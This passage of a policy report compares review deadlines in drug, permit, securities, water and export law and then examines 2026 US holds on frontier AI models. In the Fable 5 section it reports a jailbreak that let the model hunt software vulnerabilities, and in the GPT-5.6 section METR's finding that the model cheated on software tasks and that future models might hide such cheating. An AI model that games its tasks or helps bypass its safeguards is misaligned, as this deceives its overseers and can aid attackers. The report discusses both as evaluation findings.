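A deadline can cause some bad approvals and still do more good than harm. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* that getting drugs to patients sooner under the user-fee program was worth $7 billion to $11 billion to drug companies and $7 billion to $20 billion to consumers, or $14 billion to $31 billion in all. The range for consumers depends largely on how much of a drug's value its maker can capture through high prices while it holds the patent.

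An earlier version, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005), estimated that faster access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. It also estimated that at most about 56,000 years of life were lost to drugs that companies submitted under the program and that later left the market for safety reasons. The estimated gain was therefore at least three times the estimated loss.

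In that comparison, the researchers calculated the years of life gained by estimating an economic gain and converting it at about $100,000 a year. They did not count patients who lived longer because a drug arrived early. A higher value per year of life would reduce the number of years gained but leave the 56,000 years lost unchanged. Philipson and Sun (2007), in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, estimated that reduced safety cost at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. The top of that range is above the low end of the 2008 estimate of benefits, $14 billion.

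The harm estimate attributes all the harm from the withdrawn drugs to faster reviews, including harm that a slower review would not have prevented, which favors critics of the program. But it leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings, and it relies on side effect reports that doctors, patients and companies send to the FDA, although many side effects are never reported.

Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 until 2004, when it withdrew the drug because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Philipson and his colleagues used reports to the FDA to attribute 1,349 deaths to Vioxx. The epidemiologist David Graham and his colleagues instead compared Vioxx patients with people taking other painkillers, and estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks in the United States. If 44 percent were fatal and each person who died lost 16.2 years of life,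 even the lower figure implies a loss of about 627,000 years of life, twice the highest estimate of the years gained from the whole program.

An FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate of deaths as the product of a mathematical model with too many assumptions. A more basic problem with blaming the deadline is that the FDA might have approved Vioxx without any user-fee program, only later, and Merck might then have withdrawn it later too. The deadline is responsible for the harm only to the extent that a longer review would have found the risk, led to a stronger warning or kept the drug off the market.

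Philipson's work therefore doesn't refute Carpenter's. Carpenter asked whether approvals near the deadline turned out worse than other approvals, while Philipson asked whether the whole program did more good than harm. The program supplied money and reviewers as well as deadlines, so its benefits don't show what a deadline would achieve without extra staff. The Vioxx case also suggests that the harm from a single mistake with a widely used product can outweigh the benefits of years of faster approvals, so any estimate based on a few years of data is fragile.

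### Staff cuts and one-month reviews

Thousands of people left the FDA in 2025 through layoffs, retirements and resignations. The agency still met nearly all its target dates for the 53 novel drugs and biological products it approved that year, according to an Endpoints News analysis summarized in The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*. Only two reviews lasted more than 12 months after the FDA accepted the application, both because the agency had extended them to study new data. *It's About Time* (Silverman and Pham, 2026) also found that the agency had met nearly all its goals for novel products.

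Those figures cover only approved drugs, so they leave out any that were still waiting. The FDA's report also covers pending applications, and its preliminary figures for the 2025 fiscal year look slightly worse. By the end of September, the agency was meeting 8 of its 10 review goals, compared with all 10 at the same point a year earlier. The decline is less serious than it sounds because both missed goals covered small categories, and one late review in each was enough to push the agency below 90 percent.

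Timely decisions also don't show whether the reviews were as thorough as before. The remaining staff may have worked longer hours, dropped other tasks or looked less closely at each file. During the merger surge, American competition agencies met their deadlines but gave many deals less scrutiny. If hurried reviews in 2025 missed dangerous side effects, the resulting withdrawals and warnings may take years.

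Staff losses have also done damage that the review goals don't measure. The FDA's 2025 report on generic animal drugs had official performance data only up to 7 September, partly because of staff departures. The agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, and drug developers were finding it harder to deal with, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau 2026).

Meanwhile, the FDA's then commissioner, Marty Makary, launched a pilot of much shorter reviews. It gave companies vouchers for decisions in one to two months on drugs that served certain national priorities. Companies with vouchers could submit their applications in parts and talk to reviewers more often, and a council of officials from several disciplines assessed each drug. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according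 to RAPS, a professional society for people who work on regulation.

In *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, McGovern (2026) reported in November that the agency had awarded 22 vouchers, but none after Makary left in May. In *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, Liu (2026) described the program as quietly shelved, though the health department maintained that it was continuing.

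The pilot was probably too small to show whether such fast reviews are safe. Even if the FDA approved all 22 drugs, about one would have serious problems at the 5 percent rate for ordinary approvals in the revised 2008 data, and about three would at the 15 percent rate for last-minute approvals. Chance could account for that difference, and the problems could take years to emerge.

### Deadlines for AI reviews under a hold

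A deadline can affect the quality of a review even if missing it keeps the product off the market. In the drug studies, the pressure to hurry came from the agency's budget and reputation, not from the default. A legislature could create the same pressure if it chose hold by default for AI models and funded evaluators with developers' fees, especially if developers helped negotiate the targets. Rushed reviews lower the share of dangers that evaluators catch, which in the error-cost formula weakens the case for making anyone wait for a review.

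The FDA's 90 percent goal eases that pressure by letting officials finish the hardest reviews late. An AI agency with the same goal that reviewed only 10 models a year could finish only one of them late. It could instead count a review as on time if, before the deadline, it published a reason for a short, fixed extension.

The AI equivalent of a drug label is probably the set of conditions on a model's release, such as which requests it must refuse and which customers may use it without those restrictions. If evaluators and the developer leave these conditions to the final week before the deadline, they may make the kind of mistakes that Carpenter's team suspects in drug labels. The FDA now tries to tell companies six weeks before the target date for a priority drug, and eight weeks before for a standard one, which follow-up studies it expects to require. An AI law could set a similar date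 for draft conditions.

Researchers would struggle to detect a deadline effect in AI reviews. The 2012 study covered 337 drugs, and its estimate for withdrawals still had a very wide range. At 10 reviews a year, an AI agency would need more than three decades to collect as many cases, and the models and tests would have changed many times by then. The agency could learn something sooner by having a second team repeat a few completed evaluations without a deadline and publish any dangers the first team missed.

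## Comparative legal studies: what an agency's silence means in other licensing laws

The laws covered so far each deal with one kind of product. Several European countries have general statutes on what an agency's silence means, which apply to hundreds of permits. To use such a rule, officials have to decide for each permit whether it can safely be granted automatically when the agency misses its deadline. American law has no such general rule, but its laws on share offerings, water quality and exports provide examples of what agencies and applicants do as a deadline approaches.

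### Silence as a yes or a no

*The Sound of Silence in European Administrative Law* (Dragos, Kovač and Tolsma, 2020), a collection covering 13 countries and the EU, distinguishes tacit approval from *tacit refusal*, in which the law treats an agency's silence as a refusal that the applicant can challenge. None of these countries relies on only one of the two.

Tacit refusal began as a protection for applicants. French administrative courts could review only decisions, so an official could block a claim by never ruling on it. From 1864, anyone who had waited four months for a minister's answer could treat the silence as a refusal and sue. A law that keeps AI models on hold until the regulator approves them could include the same rule. Developers could then sue from a fixed date, without first having to persuade a court that the delay was unreasonable.

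Countries that adopt tacit approval, where an agency's silence counts as approval, often retreat from it. *Silence is Golden?* (de Graaf and Hoogstra, 2013), a comparison of Dutch, German and French law, reports that Spain made tacit approval the general rule in the 1990s, but with so many exceptions that silence more often meant refusal. Dragos and colleagues report that Romania has been moving from tacit approval towards tacit refusal.

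### The EU's attempt at a general rule

In 2006, the EU adopted the Services Directive to help service businesses set up in other member states. Under Article 13(4), if an authority doesn't answer an application in time, "authorisation shall be deemed to have been granted". A country may choose another rule if it is justified by "overriding reasons relating to the public interest", which can include the legitimate interests of third parties. Critics in the European Parliament had wanted to delete the provision because they saw dangers to safety and public health, and because it is difficult to prove that a permit exists when nobody issued it.

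De Graaf and Hoogstra point out that the exception could swallow the rule. Under the same directive, a country may require a permit only if an overriding public interest justifies it. The country could therefore argue that every lawful permit requirement also qualifies for the exception. Others reply that the two tests differ. A permit may be necessary because checking afterwards would be too late, yet still achieve most of its purpose if an occasional application gets through unchecked.

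The reply is weaker for frontier AI models, because one dangerous release could cause much of the harm that the review exists to prevent. De Graaf and Hoogstra conclude that tacit approval suits only simple permits that affect no third parties and pose little risk to the public interest. They then ask whether general rules could replace such permits.

Their comparison also shows how differently countries can run the same rule.

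| | Netherlands | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual time limit | 8 weeks | 3 months | 2 months |
| When the clock starts | On receipt, with a pause while the applicant supplies missing documents | When the file is complete | When the right authority has a complete file |
| When the agency can undo a tacit approval | Within six weeks of announcing it, to avoid serious harm to the public interest, or under its ordinary powers | Under its ordinary powers, but not merely because it missed the deadline | If the approval is unlawful, usually within two months |

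A Dutch agency that revokes a tacit approval on its own initiative must compensate the applicant, which discourages it from correcting mistakes. An AI agency with the same duty might hesitate to recall a model that earns millions of dollars a day.

Tacit approval isn't very secure for the applicant either. Neighbours or competitors can challenge it, and de Graaf and Hoogstra note a common view that such challenges are likely to succeed because the agency neither followed the required procedure nor gave reasons. A cautious permit holder may therefore wait until the appeal period ends before using the permit. If campaign groups could challenge AI approvals in the same way, some developers might prefer a late formal approval to a tacit one.

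An agency that approves a request by staying silent also can't set conditions for that case. In a report for the French Senate, *Proposition de loi visant à mettre l’administration au service des usagers*, Lherbier (2021) explains that tacit approval works only for requests with a yes-or-no answer. Many AI evaluations would end in approval with limits on who may use the model and for what. Dutch law partly solves this problem by automatically attaching the standard conditions for that type of permit. An AI law that allows release when the regulator misses its deadline could do the same, for instance by requiring every unreviewed model to stay on its developer's servers.

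### France reverses its rule

In November 2013, as part of President François Hollande's campaign to simplify government, France changed its general rule so that an agency's silence on an application meant approval instead of refusal. The change took effect for national agencies a year later, and for local authorities and social security bodies in 2015. The rule remains in force. Service-Public's *Rule of silence equals agreement (SVA)*, an official guide checked in June 2026, gives the example of a complete application received on 1 June, which counts as accepted on 1 August if the agency has not replied.

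From the start, more procedures were exempt from the rule than followed it. In an evaluation for the Senate, *Bilan d’application de la loi n° 2013-1005 du 12 novembre 2013*, Portelli and Sueur (2015) counted 3,600 procedures run by national agencies. Silence meant acceptance in 1,200, up from 400 before the reform, and refusal in the other 2,400. A citizen might have to search 42 decrees to find out which rule applied. The foreign ministry identified two procedures that followed the new rule and excluded 103 from it, according to a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

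The legal scholar Armand Desprairies later made a fuller count, which Lherbier reproduces. It included local authorities and other public bodies, and left out duplicates and abolished procedures. Silence meant acceptance in 1,377 procedures (46 percent) and refusal in 1,632. The table divides the refusals by reason.

| Why silence still means refusal | Procedures |
|---|---|
| Security, public order, civil liberties, constitutional principles, or EU and international obligations | 672 |
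| The request doesn't suit a tacit yes, for example because applicants are competing for one permit | 345 |
| Money or another major public interest is at stake | 241 |
| The statute itself excludes the request, for example because it is a complaint | 185 |
| Good administration, such as preventing fraud or coping with a flood of applications | 132 |
| A separate law sets its own rule | 57 |

### Did France keep dangerous activities out?

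In France, an agency's silence generally means approval, but there are exceptions. The largest category, about 41 percent of them, covers security, fundamental rights and legal obligations. Silence still means refusal for gun dealers' licences, permission to own certain weapons, entry to highly sensitive defence sites and refugee status.

Exceptions for health and the environment are harder to count. Within the group of 241, only 36 are listed under the protection of health and 15 under the environment and heritage. Many other environmental permits probably fall in the largest group, because EU law or the constitution requires a proper decision, but the table doesn't list them separately.

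For individual permits, French law sometimes gives silence a different effect on a first approval than on a renewal. A company that first applies to store and decontaminate scrapped vehicles is tacitly refused after 18 months of silence, but silence counts as acceptance when it asks to renew an existing approval. Portelli and Sueur also list renewals of marketing authorisations for human medicines among the procedures open to tacit approval.

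The distinction makes sense because an existing operator has a record. If the agency missed its deadline, an AI law could similarly keep new models on hold but allow minor updates to approved ones. The analogy is imperfect, since a scrapyard seeking renewal has operated for years, while an AI model may have been in use for only a few months. A small amount of further training can also remove the model's safeguards.

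The exceptions made the law hard to apply, even for judges. When the "thousand cows" dairy farm claimed tacit permission to combine herds, a lower court held that silence had meant acceptance. An appeal court disagreed, and the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, sided with the appeal court in September 2021. An AI law with different defaults for different models could cause similar disputes, and a developer that guessed wrong might release a model illegally.

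### Did French decisions get faster?

Portelli and Sueur state that officials began answering sooner to avoid approving something by accident. That is plausible, but they give no response times from before or after the reform. Lherbier's report six years later counts the procedures the rule covers but does not measure how long applicants wait. It concludes that the reform succeeded in extending tacit approval but made the law much harder to understand.

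Faster decisions could also be worse. An amendment filed in the Assemblée nationale opposed extending tacit approval without hiring more staff, and called for a government report on how many officials would be needed to maintain the quality of decisions. Lherbier raises a related fairness problem. If an office loses one applicant's file, that applicant gets a permit, while another with an identical file is justifiably refused.

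### Share offerings during the 2025 shutdown

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describing its business, finances and risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, the statement takes effect 20 days later unless the SEC intervenes. An amendment normally restarts the 20 days.

Companies going public seldom use this rule in normal times. They add a clause, called a *delaying amendment*, that postpones the effective date while SEC staff comment on the document and the company revises it. They wait partly because the SEC can issue a stop order against a misleading statement, and investors can sue over errors that the staff might have caught. Without the delay, a company would also usually have to set its share price 20 days before the sale, and the market might move against it in that time.

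During the 43-day government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025, the SEC sent home more than 90 percent of its staff, so ordinary reviews stopped. On 9 October, the agency announced that companies using the 20-day rule could leave the price out of the registration statement and set it later. This removed the main practical obstacle to using the rule, which companies had avoided for decades, and let them reach the market without the usual staff sign-off.

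Only a few operating companies went public this way during the shutdown. MapLight Therapeutics, a drug developer, raised about $250 million in late October, and the business-travel company Navan raised $923 million a few days later. The fund managers Bitwise and Canary Capital also used the rule to launch three funds holding the cryptocurrencies Solana, Litecoin and Hedera. Navan had filed its documents before the shutdown, so the 20-day rule cut short a review that had already begun.

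Companies filed more than 900 registration statements with the SEC during the shutdown. That total covers many kinds of offering and doesn't show how many companies had planned to use the 20-day rule. When the SEC reopened, companies whose 20 days were still running could let the period run out, or restore the delaying clause and wait for staff review. Navan's shares fell 20 percent on their first day of trading, but that doesn't show that a fuller review would have changed anything.

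Under the securities rule, a company's statement takes effect by default if the SEC does not act, but this does not count as approval. A company commits an offence if it tells investors that the SEC has found its statement accurate merely because the statement took effect. The company also remains liable for what it wrote, which explains why so few let their statements take effect without SEC review. Liability would probably restrain AI developers less. Investors can identify the company that misled them and calculate their losses, whereas victims of an AI-assisted attack may struggle to trace it to a model, and the damage could exceed what any developer can pay.

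A shutdown could affect AI reviews in the same way, because CAISI belongs to a department that depends on annual funding. OpenAI's proposal allows release when a lack of staff prevents an evaluation, so models could go on sale unevaluated during a shutdown. Pausing the review clock would prevent that, but it would also keep every flagged model off the market during a budget dispute. A law could limit the pause to models whose weights the developer planned to publish.

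### States and the one-year limit on water reviews

Under section 401 of the Clean Water Act, a company that needs a federal licence for a project, such as a dam, that may discharge into a state's waters must also ask the state to certify that the project will meet water-quality standards. The state can refuse, which blocks the licence, or attach conditions. If it doesn't act within a reasonable time, which can't exceed one year, it loses both powers, and the federal agency can license the project without its agreement.

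States often needed more than a year to review large dams. They couldn't extend the limit, so they asked companies to withdraw their requests shortly before the year ended and resubmit them, which started a new year. Companies usually agreed because the state would otherwise refuse the request.

PacifiCorp did this for years with its dams on the Klamath River in Oregon and California. Its federal licence expired in 2006, and it kept operating under temporary annual licences. In 2010, it agreed with the two states to postpone their decisions while the parties worked on a plan to remove the dams. Each year, it withdrew and resubmitted the same requests, sometimes with a one-page letter. The Hoopa Valley Tribe, which lives downstream and had not joined the agreement, complained that the old dams were running without modern environmental conditions.

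In *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC* (2019), a federal appeals court ruled for the tribe, holding that the states had lost their power over the licence by agreeing with the company to evade the one-year limit. The court noted that 27 of the 43 licence applications before the federal energy regulator were waiting for state certification, and that four had waited more than a decade.

The tribe wanted stronger protection for the river, but the ruling penalised the states' delay by removing their power to demand it. Release by default also penalises the agency by taking away its authority, which may harm the public.

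Later courts read the Hoopa Valley decision narrowly. In 2021 and 2022, two other appeals courts rejected findings that states had lost their power, because the evidence didn't show that the states had coordinated the refilings with the companies. The Hoopa Valley court had also left open how different a new request must be to start a new year. That question would be difficult for AI, since developers change their models constantly. If any change restarted the review period, an agency could ask for a trivial one on day 59. If no change did, a developer could replace the model near the deadline and leave evaluators only a few days to test it.

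### Export licences, including those for AI chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses American exports of sensitive technology, including many sales of advanced AI chips. An executive order requires BIS to decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days, and Congress has said that most applications should take about 30. If BIS misses either deadline, the exporter generally still can't ship.

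Silence does count when one agency consults another. BIS sends many applications to the State, Defense and Energy departments, and the rules treat a department that doesn't respond within 30 days as having no objection. A slow department therefore can't block a licence, but BIS must still approve it. An AI law could use the same arrangement if CAISI had to consult intelligence agencies or outside specialists, though their failure to answer a question about biological weapons would be a poor reason to assume that there is no danger.

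BIS took an average of 38 days per application in fiscal year 2023, against a goal of 30. In August 2025, Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck because of turmoil at the agency, and an official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades.

The licensing of Nvidia's H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market, shows how a government can use delay as policy. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, and the company took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. In July, Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant licences, and the first came in August. During those months, an outsider couldn't easily tell a slow review from an undeclared refusal. If AI models couldn't be released until the regulator approved them, a government could likewise delay one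 for trade or political reasons.

Congress has responded mainly by asking for information. A law passed in August 2025 requires annual reports on licence applications for exports to certain restricted foreign companies. In June 2026, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed broader measures. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Meeks, 2026) would provide that BIS "should" decide within 90 days. After 120 days, BIS would have to tell the applicant why it had not decided and ask for any information it still needed. The legislation-tracking site CongressDocket summarises the same measures as a separate bill, H.R. 8289.

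Meeks would also require quarterly figures on average and median waiting times and on applications pending for 90 days or more, with the reasons for delay. Congress's audit office would look for bottlenecks. The proposal never lets an exporter ship because BIS is late, even though its stated purpose is to stop American companies losing business to foreign ones. Chips are hard to get back once shipped, which gives legislators a reason to put pressure on the agency rather than let exports go ahead by default. The same is true of model weights once they are published.

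### How agencies and applicants get around a clock

An agency that is about to lose its power to refuse an application can deny it before the deadline. De Graaf and Hoogstra warn that a German authority might reject an application simply because its time to decide is nearly up. California's water board did something similar after the Hoopa Valley ruling, denying requests "without prejudice", which let the companies apply again. In 2022, a federal appeals court accepted that such a denial counts as acting within the one-year limit set by Congress, so the board could lawfully keep projects waiting for longer than a year.

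An AI agency facing release by default could also refuse an application on day 59. Refusal may be the safer mistake if half the biological tests are unfinished, but it would keep the model on hold, which release by default was meant to prevent. A law could limit the damage by requiring the agency to name the unfinished tests and resume them when the developer refiles, so that the second review doesn't start over.

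Agencies can also extend a deadline, less visibly, by requesting more information. In Germany, the review period starts only when the file is complete, and an applicant who disagrees with the authority about completeness has no quick remedy. Dutch legislators started the period when the application is received because they wanted officials to ask promptly for whatever was missing. In 2018, an American appeals court likewise rejected New York's argument that its one-year review period under section 401 began only once a pipeline company's application was complete. The Dutch rule seems better suited to AI, if the law also limits how often the agency may pause the review period, which Dutch law does not.

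Applicants can also exploit the rule for when the clock starts. A 2021 French bill would have started the clock for tacit approval even if the applicant had written to the wrong office. Lherbier warned that some people would do this deliberately, so that the right office received the file with little or no time left. A Senate committee declined to adopt the bill. A developer could do the same by sending test results to one agency when another was responsible for the decision, so an AI law should name a single office whose receipt of the file starts the clock.

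Statistics can hide these tactics. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can return an application without approving or denying it, and Meeks would require the agency to report those returns separately. An AI agency should also publish how many applications it returns, how many it refuses in the last week before a deadline, and the total time from a developer's first filing to a final answer, including any refiled applications.

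## Case reports: United States reviews of frontier models in 2026

The laws described so far all gave the agency some kind of deadline, but no statute set one for the reviews of frontier AI models that the US government began in June 2026. That month the government restricted models from two companies, one after release and the other before, and both restrictions ended within three weeks. Most of the details come from the companies and the press, because the government has kept its procedure secret.

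### Thirty days of voluntary access

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing "covered frontier models" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other trusted partners. Tom's Hardware reported that a draft Trump declined to sign in May had allowed 90 days.

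The 30 days cap the government's early access, but they aren't quite a review deadline, because no agency has to decide anything by the end of them. They end at the release to selected partners, which may come well before public sale. The order names no consequence if testing is unfinished on day 30 and imposes no standstill, so on paper the developer may go ahead.

The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The legal website Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement, because the order cites no statute that would allow it and Congress had not passed a new one.

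A developer can't enforce the executive order's 30-day limit in court because the order, like most executive orders, creates no legal rights against the government. If officials were still testing on day 45 and asked the developer to wait, it could refuse, but it could not use the order to make them finish.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities rather than the compute thresholds in other AI laws. This screening test measures the danger more directly than a count of operations does. But a developer can't apply it before training, and officials must examine a model before they know whether to review it. A model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon might not be covered.

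### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The first test of the government's approach came before the framework existed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*. It supplied Claude Mythos 5, a version without the same safeguards, only to trusted organizations.

Amazon then reportedly found a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards, that let Fable 5 search for software vulnerabilities. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar anyone who was not a US citizen from using either model. Anthropic had no way to tell citizens from other users, so it shut off access for everyone.

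The company complied but disputed the reason. It called the jailbreak "narrow" and said it gave attackers no more help than they could get from other models already on the market. If so, the withdrawal prevented little harm.

Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, and users got the model back on 1 July, 19 days after losing it. While the model was unavailable, Anthropic worked with officials on a system to detect and block jailbreak attempts. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. In a letter to Anthropic, he reportedly wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and collaborate with the government on future releases.

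The hold therefore ended with a repair and a set of promises. The developer probably spent much of the 19 days building the new safeguard, which a larger testing staff would not have sped up much. A law that sets a review deadline should probably count such time separately, as merger law does with the time companies spend collecting documents. Otherwise an agency could miss its deadline because the developer was still fixing the model.

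The case supports the earlier argument for reviewing models after release. Another company found the jailbreak, which came to light within three days of Fable 5's public release. Anthropic could then withdraw the model because it had not published the weights.

Withdrawing a released model also does harm that the error-cost formula left out. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that universities, health systems and banks now build on frontier models, and that the shutdown cut off Anthropic's customers without warning. Customers who have built services on a model may have to stop work when it is withdrawn, which is worse for them than waiting for a new model. If officials withdraw models on suspicion and often turn out to be wrong, releasing models and recalling them later looks less attractive than it did in the formula.

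The citizenship rule also shows how limited release can fail. Officials restricted one group of users, but the developer could not identify them, so the restriction led to a complete shutdown. If an AI law allowed release to vetted customers while a review was overdue, it would need to require developers to have a working way to vet them beforehand.

### GPT-5.6

In the second case, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

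OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a limited preview instead of the general launch it had planned. Officials were to approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told staff he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch, so the hold lasted about 12 days.

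The review took longer. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic shut off its models on 12 June, so at least 26 days passed between the first contact and the clearance. As with European mergers, much of the examination took place before the period that outsiders could count. The delay was 12 days from the planned launch date, but counting from the first contact might suggest that the government had used nearly all of a 30-day review.

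Nobody cited a legal power for the request. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but the government had just used export controls against a rival. OpenAI said publicly that it did not want this kind of access process to become the long-term default and, like Anthropic, asked for a repeatable procedure.

It is also unclear whose approval was needed. Axios reported that Lutnick spoke to Altman two days before the preview and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. If every agency must approve, the hold lasts as long as the slowest one takes. Export licensing avoids this by assuming that a consulted department has no objection if it doesn't respond.

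The reported concern was GPT-5.6's hacking ability, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a different problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setting, according to the Center for AI Safety. METR was reassured that OpenAI seemed to be catching such behavior, but warned that future models might hide it better. Clearance after a review of one danger is little evidence that a model is safe in other ways, and buyers may not know which dangers the reviewers considered.

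### Two short holds

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Status when the government acted | Fable 5 on public release; Mythos 5 with trusted organizations | Not yet released |
| Who acted | Commerce Department | Two White House offices, with the Commerce Secretary also involved |
| Authority | Export controls | A request |
| Restriction | No access for non-citizens, which became a full shutdown | Approved partners only |
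| Length | 19 days for Fable 5 | About 12 days |
| What ended it | A new safeguard, promises from Anthropic and government approval | Government approval |

In practice, both cases worked as holds by default. The developers waited for officials to approve, and no deadline would have let them proceed if officials had not responded. Although the order disclaimed preclearance, what the government had done to Anthropic mattered more to a developer deciding whether to launch.

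Supporters of holding by default can fairly point out that neither hold lasted long, and short holds are much easier to justify than long ones. Using the earlier hypothetical figures for a model that can be recalled, a 19-day hold makes sense when the chance of danger is above about 3.7 percent, compared with 10.7 percent for a 60-day hold.

But two cases are weak evidence about how long reviews usually take. If half of all such reviews ran past 30 days, there would still be a one-in-four chance that both of these finished in time. The government was also dealing with only two developers, both large and well connected, and a cabinet secretary was following both cases. A small company eighth in the queue could wait longer. The EPA's chemical reviews show how slow holds can become once they are routine.

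The cases can't show whether the holds prevented any attacks, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. They also don't show what officials would do at a deadline, since no binding deadline applied. By early December, no review appeared to have overrun the order's 30 days, though an overrun in a secret procedure might not have become public.

### Who does the testing

Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the design of the framework and consult the White House and the Commerce Department. The order names CAISI's parent agency but not CAISI itself.

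CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reported in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, so it has averaged roughly 15 evaluations a year, more than the 12 reviews a year assumed in the queueing example. But the total includes tests done both before and after release, and an evaluation may be anything from a few benchmark runs to a long investigation, so the total doesn't show how many full reviews CAISI could finish in 30 days.

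CAISI's budget suggests that it can employ few technical staff. IFP, a think tank that wants Congress to spend more on CAISI, puts its operating budget at about $15 million, part of which is a temporary loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, the whole budget would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing or outside specialists.

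The administration asked Congress for $27 million for the 2027 fiscal year, before the spring's new models had shown how well AI could hack. IFP estimates that CAISI could do a basic version of its job for $26 million but would need $84 million to do all of it. IFP is an advocate, and it based these estimates partly on staffing at similar bodies. IFP adds that if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on AI evaluation as Britain does, it would spend $850 million a year.

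The government is short of more than money. CISA, the agency responsible for defending the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to an earlier Mythos model weeks after its release, according to IFP. Chris Fall became CAISI's director in April and resigned in July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, less than two weeks before the framework was due. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained that the government had done "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work", in remarks to Politico quoted by PYMNTS. His criticism may be partisan, but the budget supports it.

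In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described CAISI as "tiny" and still without a permanent leader. Its staff were reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence. A review led by political appointees may move fast when they want it to, but outsiders would find it even harder to tell whether a delay came from a slow evaluation or a political decision.

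ABC News also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized by Gizmodo. But NIST still lists work on Chinese models, including one released in August, and a draft guide open for comment until February 2027. The pause seems to apply mainly to reviews of unreleased American models, which are the most relevant here.

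CAISI has also changed its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns the renamed body to lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical weapons. The NSA-led benchmark is classified and covers hacking. A full review of a frontier model may therefore need results from two organizations with different secrecy rules, and either could finish late.

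Foreign evaluators could share some of the work, but their access is uncertain. In September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If American testers must go first, a delay in their review would also delay British testing, and American officials with incomplete results would have no British results to consult.

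### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework roughly on time. The 60-day deadline was 1 August, and on 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Technology companies came to Washington the next day to go through it. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it, so only companies that might take part would know the details. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and Conner also described it as unpublished in mid-October.

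The framework may well contain rules for when the review period starts, how it can be extended and what happens when it runs out. If so, companies that have read the framework can plan around those rules, but customers, smaller developers and Congress can't, and nobody outside can check whether officials follow them. Keeping the framework secret also removes the pressure that a missed deadline normally puts on an agency. The FDA's targets work partly because it must report every year how often it met them.

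The government has a reasonable case for keeping the tests themselves secret, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass, and an attacker might learn what to try. De Mooy accepts this but points to export controls, where the government has long published the thresholds that make a product subject to control while classifying how it assesses the danger. A deadline reveals even less than a threshold, and knowing that a review lasts 30 days probably wouldn't help an attacker.

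The White House turned to self-regulation on September 29, when Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The accord leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later.

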